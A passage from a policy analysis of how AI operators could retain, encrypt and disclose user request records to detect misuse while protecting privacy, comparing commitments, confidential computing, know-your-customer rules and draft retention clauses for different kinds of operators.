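The Google researchers also tested whether the proof made a practical difference. They compared Urania with a version modelled on Clio and tried to tell from the output whether a given conversation had been in the data. The attack did little better than guessing against Urania, and only somewhat better than that against the Clio-based version. An operator with a well-run system like Clio may therefore gain less from the formal guarantee than the definition suggests, at least against the attacks researchers have tried so far.

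### Codes that confirm a text later

A hash lets an operator keep almost nothing and still check a text that someone produces later. As explained earlier, anyone can test guesses against the hash of a short text. A cryptographic commitment prevents this by mixing in a long random number:

c = H(r ‖ m)

Here m is the prompt and response, r is the random number, H is the hash function, and ‖ means the two are joined. The operator computes c while it handles the request, keeps c and gives r to the customer. If a dispute arises, the customer produces m and r, and the operator hashes them again. The result won't match c if the customer has changed even a single comma. Until then, c reveals nothing useful about the text, provided the operator has deleted r.

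At 32 bytes each, commitments for 100 million requests would take up 3.2 gigabytes, compared with 800 gigabytes for the text at 8 kilobytes per request. The operator could also combine each day's commitments into a single code and publish it, so that nobody, including the operator, could later alter the list without detection. With a common method called a Merkle tree, proving that one request belongs to a day's list of 3.3 million takes only 22 hashes, or 704 bytes.

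An operator cannot detect misuse, such as requests about explosives, from commitments alone. Commitments are useful alongside customer-held storage, because a customer that must produce the original text can't replace it with innocent text.

### Hardware that keeps its owner out

All these arrangements require the customer to trust that the operator's software does what the operator says. That trust has sometimes been misplaced. According to *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference* (Kang, 2026), the security company Dragos reported evidence in November 2026 of privacy failures at several companies that run AI models, including on requests marked for zero data retention. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many such companies, then removed 125 of their endpoints from its zero-retention list.

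Confidential computing gives users evidence for some of what they would otherwise have to take on trust. The processor encrypts a running program's memory with a key that the machine's owner can't obtain. When the machine starts, the hardware also hashes the software and signs the hash with a key that the chip's manufacturer has certified. A remote user can check this signed report, called an attestation, to see which program is running.

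A small company called sol pbc uses confidential processing for a journal app. According to *confidential processing is open to everyone* (jer and extro, 2026), the company runs a model on AMD and NVIDIA chips in Microsoft's cloud, and the hardware prevents Microsoft from reading what the model processes. The app sends data only after verifying AMD's signature on the processor's report, a fresh signed statement of what the machine booted, and separate evidence from the NVIDIA chip (jer and extro, 2026). The expected values for these checks are built into the published app, so the company can't change them for one user without releasing a new version to everyone.

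Attestation proves which program ran, but not that the program is harmless. If a program copies every prompt to a hidden log, the hardware will still certify it. Someone therefore has to read the source code and confirm that it produces the attested hash. By mid-October sol pbc had built its software image twice with identical results, but no outsider had reproduced the build. Cohere, a larger Canadian company, sells a confidential service that it says neither it nor the cloud provider can see into. It plans to publish the serving software so that auditors can check it for logging and leaks, according to *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026).

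The hardware has weaknesses too. In 2025, an attack called *TEE.fail* extracted secret keys from protected Intel and AMD machines with less than $1,000 of equipment. The attack requires physical access, which a remote hacker lacks but the machine's owner always has. Confidential computing currently protects better against a curious employee or a software intruder than against an operator determined to cheat.

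Storage that the operator cannot read could still help with misuse. A safety classifier could run inside the protected machine, read every prompt and release only an alert, and customers could verify that it released nothing else. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads OpenAI's team for such systems, proposes combining encryption, confidential computing and attestation in roughly this way. Tetali lists software updates among the unsolved problems. If the machine also stores text that only one approved program can open, somebody must be able to approve each improved classifier, because it has a different hash. Whoever can approve a new classifier could also approve a program that exports everything.

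### The same questions for each design

The table assumes that customers have turned on their own keys, and all of Anthropic's optional controls.

| Design | Who can decrypt | Who reviews a flag | What a court could obtain, and from whom | If the customer is the wrongdoer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private Safety Processing | The customer, and OpenAI's software through the customer's key | Software, then the customer | Alerts and an index from OpenAI, text from the customer | OpenAI can act on the alert but must ask the suspect for the text |
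| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer, and Anthropic's software through the customer's key | Software, then the customer | Usage metadata from Anthropic, text from the customer | The suspect gets the flag and holds the evidence |
| Private summaries | Nobody, once the operator deletes the conversations | Operator staff, who see only groups | Summaries from the operator | A small group never appears |
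| Commitments | Nobody, from the code alone | There are no flags | Codes from the operator, text from whoever kept it | The operator can prove that a text is false, but can't recover a missing one |
| Confidential computing without storage | Only the approved program, while it runs | Software, then whoever gets the alert | Usage metadata and alerts from the operator | The alert is the only evidence about content |

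### What a court could order

Storing content with customers would make a demand like the publishers' for 20 million ChatGPT conversations much harder to carry out. The publishers got those conversations from a single company. If thousands of businesses each held their own records, an opponent would have to pursue them one at a time, and each business could defend its own secrets.

Storing logs on customers' servers might still not fully protect OpenAI from court orders. In August, *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* noted that neither company had addressed whether someone suing it could get logs from its customers' servers. American civil courts can order a party to produce documents in its "possession, custody, or control". A plaintiff could argue that OpenAI controls records that its software can open. OpenAI could reply that customers let it use the records only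 for safety checks and can withdraw that permission. That reply seems stronger, but OpenAI's system sets the 30-day expiry date on each record. A judge who was willing to stop OpenAI from deleting its users' chats might at least ask it to set a later date.

Police could also go to the cloud company that stores the records, though without the key they might get only encrypted files. In 2017, the US Department of Justice advised prosecutors to seek a business's data from the business itself where practical, unless this would compromise the investigation, as it would if the business were the suspect.

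A court could try to make an operator rewrite its software. In 2016 the FBI obtained an order for Apple to write a program that would help unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple resisted, and the FBI dropped the request after it found another way in, so no higher court decided whether such an order was lawful. An operator that can approve new software for its protected machines could face the same demand.

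### When the customer is the suspect

Most of the reasons Anthropic gives for its system concern attacks on the customer. If a thief is using a hospital's key, the hospital wants to catch the thief and will gladly search its own records. An employer will usually also want to know if an employee is using its account to write malware, although it may prefer to handle it quietly.

Suppose instead that a security firm has a contract for a frontier model and secretly breaks into its clients' competitors. The software detects this and alerts the firm, which now knows what triggered the alert. The firm can delete the records, stop its key service from responding, or hand over only the ten conversations that look like ordinary testing. It can also open an account elsewhere and avoid the same mistake.

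OpenAI's main answer is the signal that it receives whether or not the customer cooperates, which lets it suspend the firm without reading any content. But an honest testing firm could set off the same alert. In the earlier example, counting flags caught about ten legitimate researchers for each attacker. If OpenAI acted on categories and severity alone, it might make errors at a similar rate. If it waited for an explanation, it would be relying on evidence chosen by the suspect. Gogia described the system as a way to detect abuse, not a forensic record, and thought that zero retention moves the burden of investigation to the customer without removing it.

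Another answer is to enforce the contract, which requires customers to keep the records for 30 days. OpenAI should be able to tell from its index when a record is missing, and could reasonably treat that as grounds for suspension. Suspension would punish the firm, but it would not help the firm's victims find out what had happened to them.

OpenAI can also move a suspected customer to Safety Retention, under which OpenAI staff may read flagged content. However, OpenAI promises in its terms to notify the customer in writing first, which warns the suspect. The change also helps only with the customer's later activity, because earlier records remain in the customer's own account.

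Anthropic relies more on choosing its customers. Only eligible organisations can use the system, live classifiers still block dangerous requests, and Anthropic keeps usage metadata. These protections are sensible if the customers are large banks, which have a lot to lose and answer to their own regulators. They are weaker for a new, unknown company, or for a business that resells the model and would be investigating its own paying users.

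Technical changes could close part of the gap. Amazon's storage service has a setting that stops everyone, including the account's owner, from deleting a file before a set date. An operator could require customers to use it for safety records, but a customer could still make the files unreadable by disabling its master key. To prevent that, the operator could encrypt each record so that either the customer or an independent body could open it. The operator could also keep a cryptographic commitment to the original text, to detect whether the customer had produced an altered copy from elsewhere.

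The independent body could then read every customer's flagged conversations. Thieves and courts would again have a single place to seek them, and customers would have to trust one more organisation. Splitting the body's key among five organisations, at least three of which had to agree to open a record, would reduce the danger but slow down an urgent investigation. Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates as challenges that these systems have yet to solve. Until then, an operator that suspects its own customer will often have only an alert and usage records, with no independent way to find out what the customer asked.

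## Which record duty fits which kind of operator

Lawmakers do not need to give every operator the same duty, because a firm that rents out machines and a developer that runs a public chatbot hold very different records. The main proposals for compute operators so far call for only metadata, but they mostly address model training rather than the requests people send to models.

### What researchers and governments have proposed

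Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed checks modelled on those banks make on their clients. The scheme would apply only to customers using about as much computing power as it took to train GPT-4, or more. Operators would record each customer's registration, directors and owners, including the owners' home addresses, nationalities and government identity numbers. They would also record the stated purpose of the work and watch for use that didn't match it. The scheme leaves out inference, and Egan and Heim write that operators would not need to see customers' code or data.

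Both researchers also helped to write *Governing Through the Cloud*, so it is not independent support for the idea. The paper would have compute operators keep records, partly so that investigators can work out who was responsible after an accident. Regulators could ask for summaries of computing use, while detailed records would stay with the operator unless an investigation or court case required them. The paper excludes services that offer ready-made models. It also argues that the harm to privacy is limited because the customers affected are a few large companies, and laws such as the GDPR mainly protect individuals. That is a good argument about a developer renting 10,000 chips, but it does not apply to people who type prompts into a chatbot.

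The US Commerce Department came closest to imposing a general duty. Its proposed rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), covers companies that rent out computing infrastructure, including bare machines. They would collect each customer's name, address, email address, phone number, means of payment and network addresses, and verify the identity of foreign customers. They would keep identity records for two years after the customer last used or closed the account, and let only staff who needed the records see them. They would also report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The Department left out national identity numbers because it considered collecting them too burdensome and unnecessary. The rule would not require companies to collect prompts, and it probably would not reach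 a hosted chatbot, because it covers services on which customers can run software they choose.

The AI policy database AGORA's entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* lists the rule as proposed but not enacted. The US government has since used export controls to impose similar checks. By February 2026, it was attaching them to particular chip licences and agreements with other countries, according to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026). A broader rule, which took effect on 19 November, requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China and certain other countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). To comply, an operator has to know who owns its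 customers and how much computing they use, but not what they ask a model.

The Remote Access Security Act, a bill before Congress, would give the Commerce Department clearer authority over rented computing. The House of Representatives passed it in January 2026, and it was still awaiting a Senate vote at the end of July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). The Senate's version covers only rented infrastructure. The House's version could also cover ready-made software, which would let the government control who may use American AI models, according to IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from an AI policy institute. Even the House's version would regulate only access and would not require operators to store what people type.

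Policymakers have settled for identity and usage records several times. This is weak evidence that such records are enough to detect misuse of a running model, because the proposals are mainly meant to identify who is training powerful models or using restricted chips, and metadata is well suited to that.

### Four questions to ask about an operator

A regulator deciding what an operator should keep could first ask whether the operator can see request content at all. An operator that can't would have to redesign its service to comply with a duty to store content.

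The regulator should also ask which company is best placed to detect misuse. Detecting misuse requires the text, or signals derived from it, as well as knowledge of how the model behaves and what attacks on it look like.

A request can pass through an app's maker, a reseller, a host and a model developer, so another company may already keep the record. Each extra copy could also be stolen. If all four companies kept a copy and each had an independent 1% chance of a leak in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 3.9% (1 − 0.99⁴). The extra copies would help detect misuse only if their holders could see something the others could not.

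The benefit of storing text depends on how dangerous the model is. Storing everyone's prompts for a month might be justified to catch someone designing a pathogen, but not to catch someone writing spam.

| | Firm renting bare machines | Cloud hosting a frontier model | Developer serving its own model | Small host of open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Can it see content?** | Not under its usual design and contract | Yes | Yes | Yes |
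| **Is it best placed to detect misuse?** | No | Partly, because it has the text but the developer knows the model | Yes | Usually, because no developer is watching |
| **Does another party keep the record?** | The customer may, unless the customer is the attacker | The customer may | A business customer may, but usually nobody does for consumers | An app's maker or reseller may |
| **How dangerous is the model?** | The firm may not know | Potentially very | Potentially very, for its newest models | It varies, and anyone can download it |

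### A firm that rents out bare machines

The one serious argument for content retention here is that sometimes only the firm renting out the chips would keep the text. Suppose a criminal downloads a model and runs it on eight rented chips to write malware. No developer or model host sees the prompts, and the criminal will not keep a log that the police could use.

But the firm would have to capture far more than prompts. A customer's rented machines may hold source code, medical records or a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. The firm also can't tell in advance which customers run chatbots for criminals, so it would have to look inside every machine.

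Metadata is much more useful when a firm rents out machines than it is for telling two chatbot users apart. If investigators trace an attack to a rented machine, they mainly need to know who rented it, how that person paid and where they connected from. The rental firm already has most of this information.

A duty that applied only to the largest customers would miss criminals who use little computing power. Eight chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations per second, would need about 200 years to reach 2 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly the usual estimate for training GPT-4. Egan and Heim's threshold makes sense for finding developers of powerful models, but a rule against misuse should require basic identity records for small customers too. More thorough checks, such as those on owners and directors, could be limited to large customers.

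### A cloud that hosts a frontier model

A cloud company may hold request text that the developer can't see, as AWS does for Claude Fable 5. If AWS kept only metadata, an attacker banned from Anthropic's own service could move to AWS, and only the attacker would have the text of their requests. This is the best reason for a retention duty to follow the model across platforms, as Anthropic's contractual rule does.

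The best argument for letting large clouds keep only metadata is that their customers are mostly businesses they can identify through contracts and bills. When AWS suspects a violation, it may ask the customer to explain, and it can suspend a customer who doesn't reply. A bank that gets such a request can check its own logs. AWS also keeps only flagged text for most OpenAI models, so a large cloud can evidently host powerful models without storing all request content.

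Storing all the text on each cloud also leaves a gap. Anthropic offers Fable models through its own platform and the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. An attacker with an account on each could split the requests evenly among them, and no company would have the whole pattern, however long it kept the text. The companies would do better to compare account details and flags. For a similar problem with compute customers, Egan and Heim suggest private set intersection, which lets two companies find the entries that appear on both their lists without revealing the rest. Egan and Heim warn that American competition law may restrict such sharing, although US authorities have said that a well-designed scheme for sharing cyber threat information would be unlikely to raise concerns.

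A cloud provider should therefore keep metadata and flagged text by default. If a regulator decides that a particular model justifies storing all text, only the provider should be required to keep a copy, since it already has the text.

### A developer that serves its own model

The case for storing content is strongest for developers. They see the requests, know their models best and often release their most dangerous models on their own platforms first. They also write the classifiers, so they are the ones who can search old text after discovering that a classifier missed something. When people use a chatbot at home, usually no company other than the developer keeps a record that investigators could use.

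But developers also have the most users, and most of their models are much less dangerous than their best one. A duty to store everything would capture hundreds of millions of ordinary conversations to find a few attackers, many of whom the developer could catch by counting flagged requests. This is a strong reason to limit content retention to designated models, provided the list stays short.

Such a list could grow quickly. Anthropic's had two models on 9 June 2026, four at the end of August and six by 9 November, and the first two were still on it. Anthropic describes a listed model as a substantial step up from earlier generations that creates elevated risk if misused. If a law mainly compared each model with its predecessors, almost every new flagship could qualify. A regulator should instead test whether a model gives dangerous help that people can't easily get elsewhere, and remove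 the model from the list once that help is easy to get elsewhere.

A developer also has a conflict of interest if its logs could reveal its own failures. *Governing Through the Cloud* warns that a company that both builds AI and runs the hardware has an unusually strong incentive to report falsely, and suggests inspections and whistleblower protections. The same concern applies to stored prompts, so a duty to keep them should also require prompt scanning and reports that an inspector can check.

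### A small host of open models

A small company that serves downloadable models may be the only company monitoring how its customers use them. Those customers may include people whom larger companies have banned, and someone may have retrained the model so that it no longer refuses dangerous requests. These are good reasons to want records of its prompts, and perhaps stronger than the reasons for wanting them from a careful developer whose model refuses most dangerous requests.

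An attacker who wants to avoid the host's logs can run the same model on a rented machine, so stored request text would mostly catch people who are careless or can't set up a model themselves.

A small host may also be worse at protecting a large archive. The minor company behind the Chat & Ask AI app, for example, exposed a huge number of messages through an open database. And a small host has to spread the cost of compliance over fewer customers. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that American financial firms spent $40.7 billion on financial crime compliance in 2022. Compliance costs on that scale could leave only the largest hosts in business.

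Small hosts should keep metadata and a count of flagged requests for each account, along with the text of those requests for a short review. They could flag requests with models that OpenAI gives away for this purpose instead of building their own classifier. The count would let a host ban a persistent attacker without storing everyone else's prompts, though it would not stop anyone from running a model privately.

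### If misuse moves elsewhere

A duty that covers only some operators may send attackers to others. Companies and individuals warned the Commerce Department in 2021 that its planned restrictions could drive foreign customers to foreign providers, and some doubted that identity checks would stop skilled attackers. Recent experience with chip controls supports the concern about displacement. The United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent similar chips in other countries. According to IAPS, the amount they reportedly rent could increase China's access to advanced AI computing by about 60%. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the November rule as a way to stop such rentals.

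A little arithmetic shows how much movement a content duty can tolerate. Let c₀ be the share of attackers that operators catch without the duty, c₁ the share they catch with it, and c₂ the share that someone catches after they move elsewhere. If a fraction m of attackers move, the duty increases the number caught only if:

m < (c₁ − c₀) / (c₁ − c₂)

Suppose flags let operators catch 50% of attackers and stored text lets them catch 60%, but only 10% of attackers who leave get caught. The duty to store text then helps only if fewer than 20% of attackers leave. If 30% leave, operators and others together catch 45 out of 100 attackers, compared with 50 using flags.

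This calculation leaves out the harm that each attacker does. An attacker forced to use a much weaker model may fail even if no one catches them, so driving attackers away can be worthwhile. That benefit is largest when hosted models are far ahead of downloadable ones, and it disappears when they are about equally good at the dangerous task. Displacement is therefore a strong objection to storing content for ordinary models, but a weaker one for a model with no close downloadable substitute.

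Attackers may also divide their work among operators. When American banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000, people broke large sums into smaller ones. *Governing Through the Cloud* argues that a large training run would be difficult to split this way. If the reporting threshold were just above the size of current models, and the next generation needed ten times as much computing, a developer would have to use more than ten providers to stay below it. But someone with five dangerous questions can divide them among five chatbots in a few minutes, so a threshold that works for training does not protect against misuse that takes only a few requests.

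A duty to retain usage metadata is less likely to drive away honest customers than a duty to retain request content, because most operators already collect metadata and it reveals much less. The metadata duty is therefore easier to apply to all operators, including the rental firms that attackers would turn to if they left hosted models. But it would have to apply in other countries too, or attackers could rent machines abroad.

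### If rental firms have to look inside

Firms that rent out bare machines could object that any record duty will eventually force them to inspect systems they promise not to enter. The i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, told the Commerce Department that even the department's proposed identity rule could harm people who value the privacy of sensitive personal and commercial information.

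This objection is decisive against requiring rental firms to store content. A firm would have to install monitoring software on the customer's machine or get the customer's encryption keys, and an intruder could use the same access to steal the customer's data. Contracts such as CoreWeave's with Meta would need rewriting, and confidential computing would become useless to customers who wanted to keep their data from the firm.

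This objection is much weaker against a duty to keep names, payments and hours of use, which a rental firm can record without accessing the rented machine. But a regulator unhappy with these records might ask for hardware readings every second, and then for software to interpret them. A law could prevent this by stating that it does not require or authorise rental firms to inspect what customers run.

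The regulator could still reach a customer who uses rented machines to serve a model to others. The Bureau of Industry and Security's 2024 proposal would let American infrastructure companies work only with foreign resellers that run their own identity checks. If a company received evidence that a reseller was not running them, it would have to end the relationship within 30 days. A law on AI records could similarly make rental firms require any customer who serves a model to keep the records required of model hosts. The customer would then hold the records about its users, and the rental firm would only need to know who the customer was.

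### Three draft clauses

The regulator could choose among three clauses, each adding to the one before. The periods are placeholders because no operator has published the tests needed to set them.

The metadata-only clause could read:

> An operator must keep each customer's verified name, contact details and means of payment until one year after the account closes. It must keep the account, time, network address, model or hardware, and quantity of each use for 90 days. This clause does not require or authorise an operator to inspect a customer's system or to keep a field in which a customer, user or model can write freely.

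This clause works only if serious misuse shows up in volume, identity or links between accounts, or if investigators learn of an attack another way and mainly need a name. Under it, operators will not be able to distinguish the biology class from the would-be attackers in the earlier example. It also depends on reliable identity checks, and identities may become harder to verify as AI gets better at forging documents. It suits rental firms and could serve as a minimum for everyone else.

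A second clause would add flags:

> An operator whose software handles requests in readable form must check each request for the kinds of misuse listed in this law. It must keep a count of flags for each account for six months. It must keep the text of a flagged request for up to 30 days to review the flag, and delete the text sooner if the review clears the request.

The flag clause suits small hosts, clouds and developers for most of their models. It relies on the classifier catching at least some of each attacker's requests, and on reviewers usually being able to judge a flagged request without the unflagged ones around it. It also relies on lawmakers keeping the list of misuses short. A government that added "insulting public officials" to the list could use the system to find its critics, even though operators stored very little text.

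A third clause would require content for a few models:

If a regulator has tested and designated a model, the operator whose software runs it must keep all prompts and outputs for up to 30 days and scan them within three days. A person may read them only after a flag or under a court order. The designation ends after one year unless new tests support it. Each year, the operator must report how many confirmed attacks it found only by searching unflagged text, and how old that text was.

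The content clause makes sense only if attackers need this particular model, searching stored text finds attacks that flag counts miss, and the operator can protect the archive. It also needs a regulator with enough expertise to test models and enough resolve to take them off the list. Customers could hold the encrypted text instead, but this would mean relying on them when they are suspects. In the EU, the content clause would be by far the hardest of the three to defend in court.

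The regulator could use the yearly report to decide whether to end or adjust a designation. If an operator stored a billion conversations and found no attacks that flags had missed, the regulator could return the model to the flag clause. If the operator found 40 such attacks, all in text less than a week old, the regulator could keep the designation and shorten the retention window to seven days.
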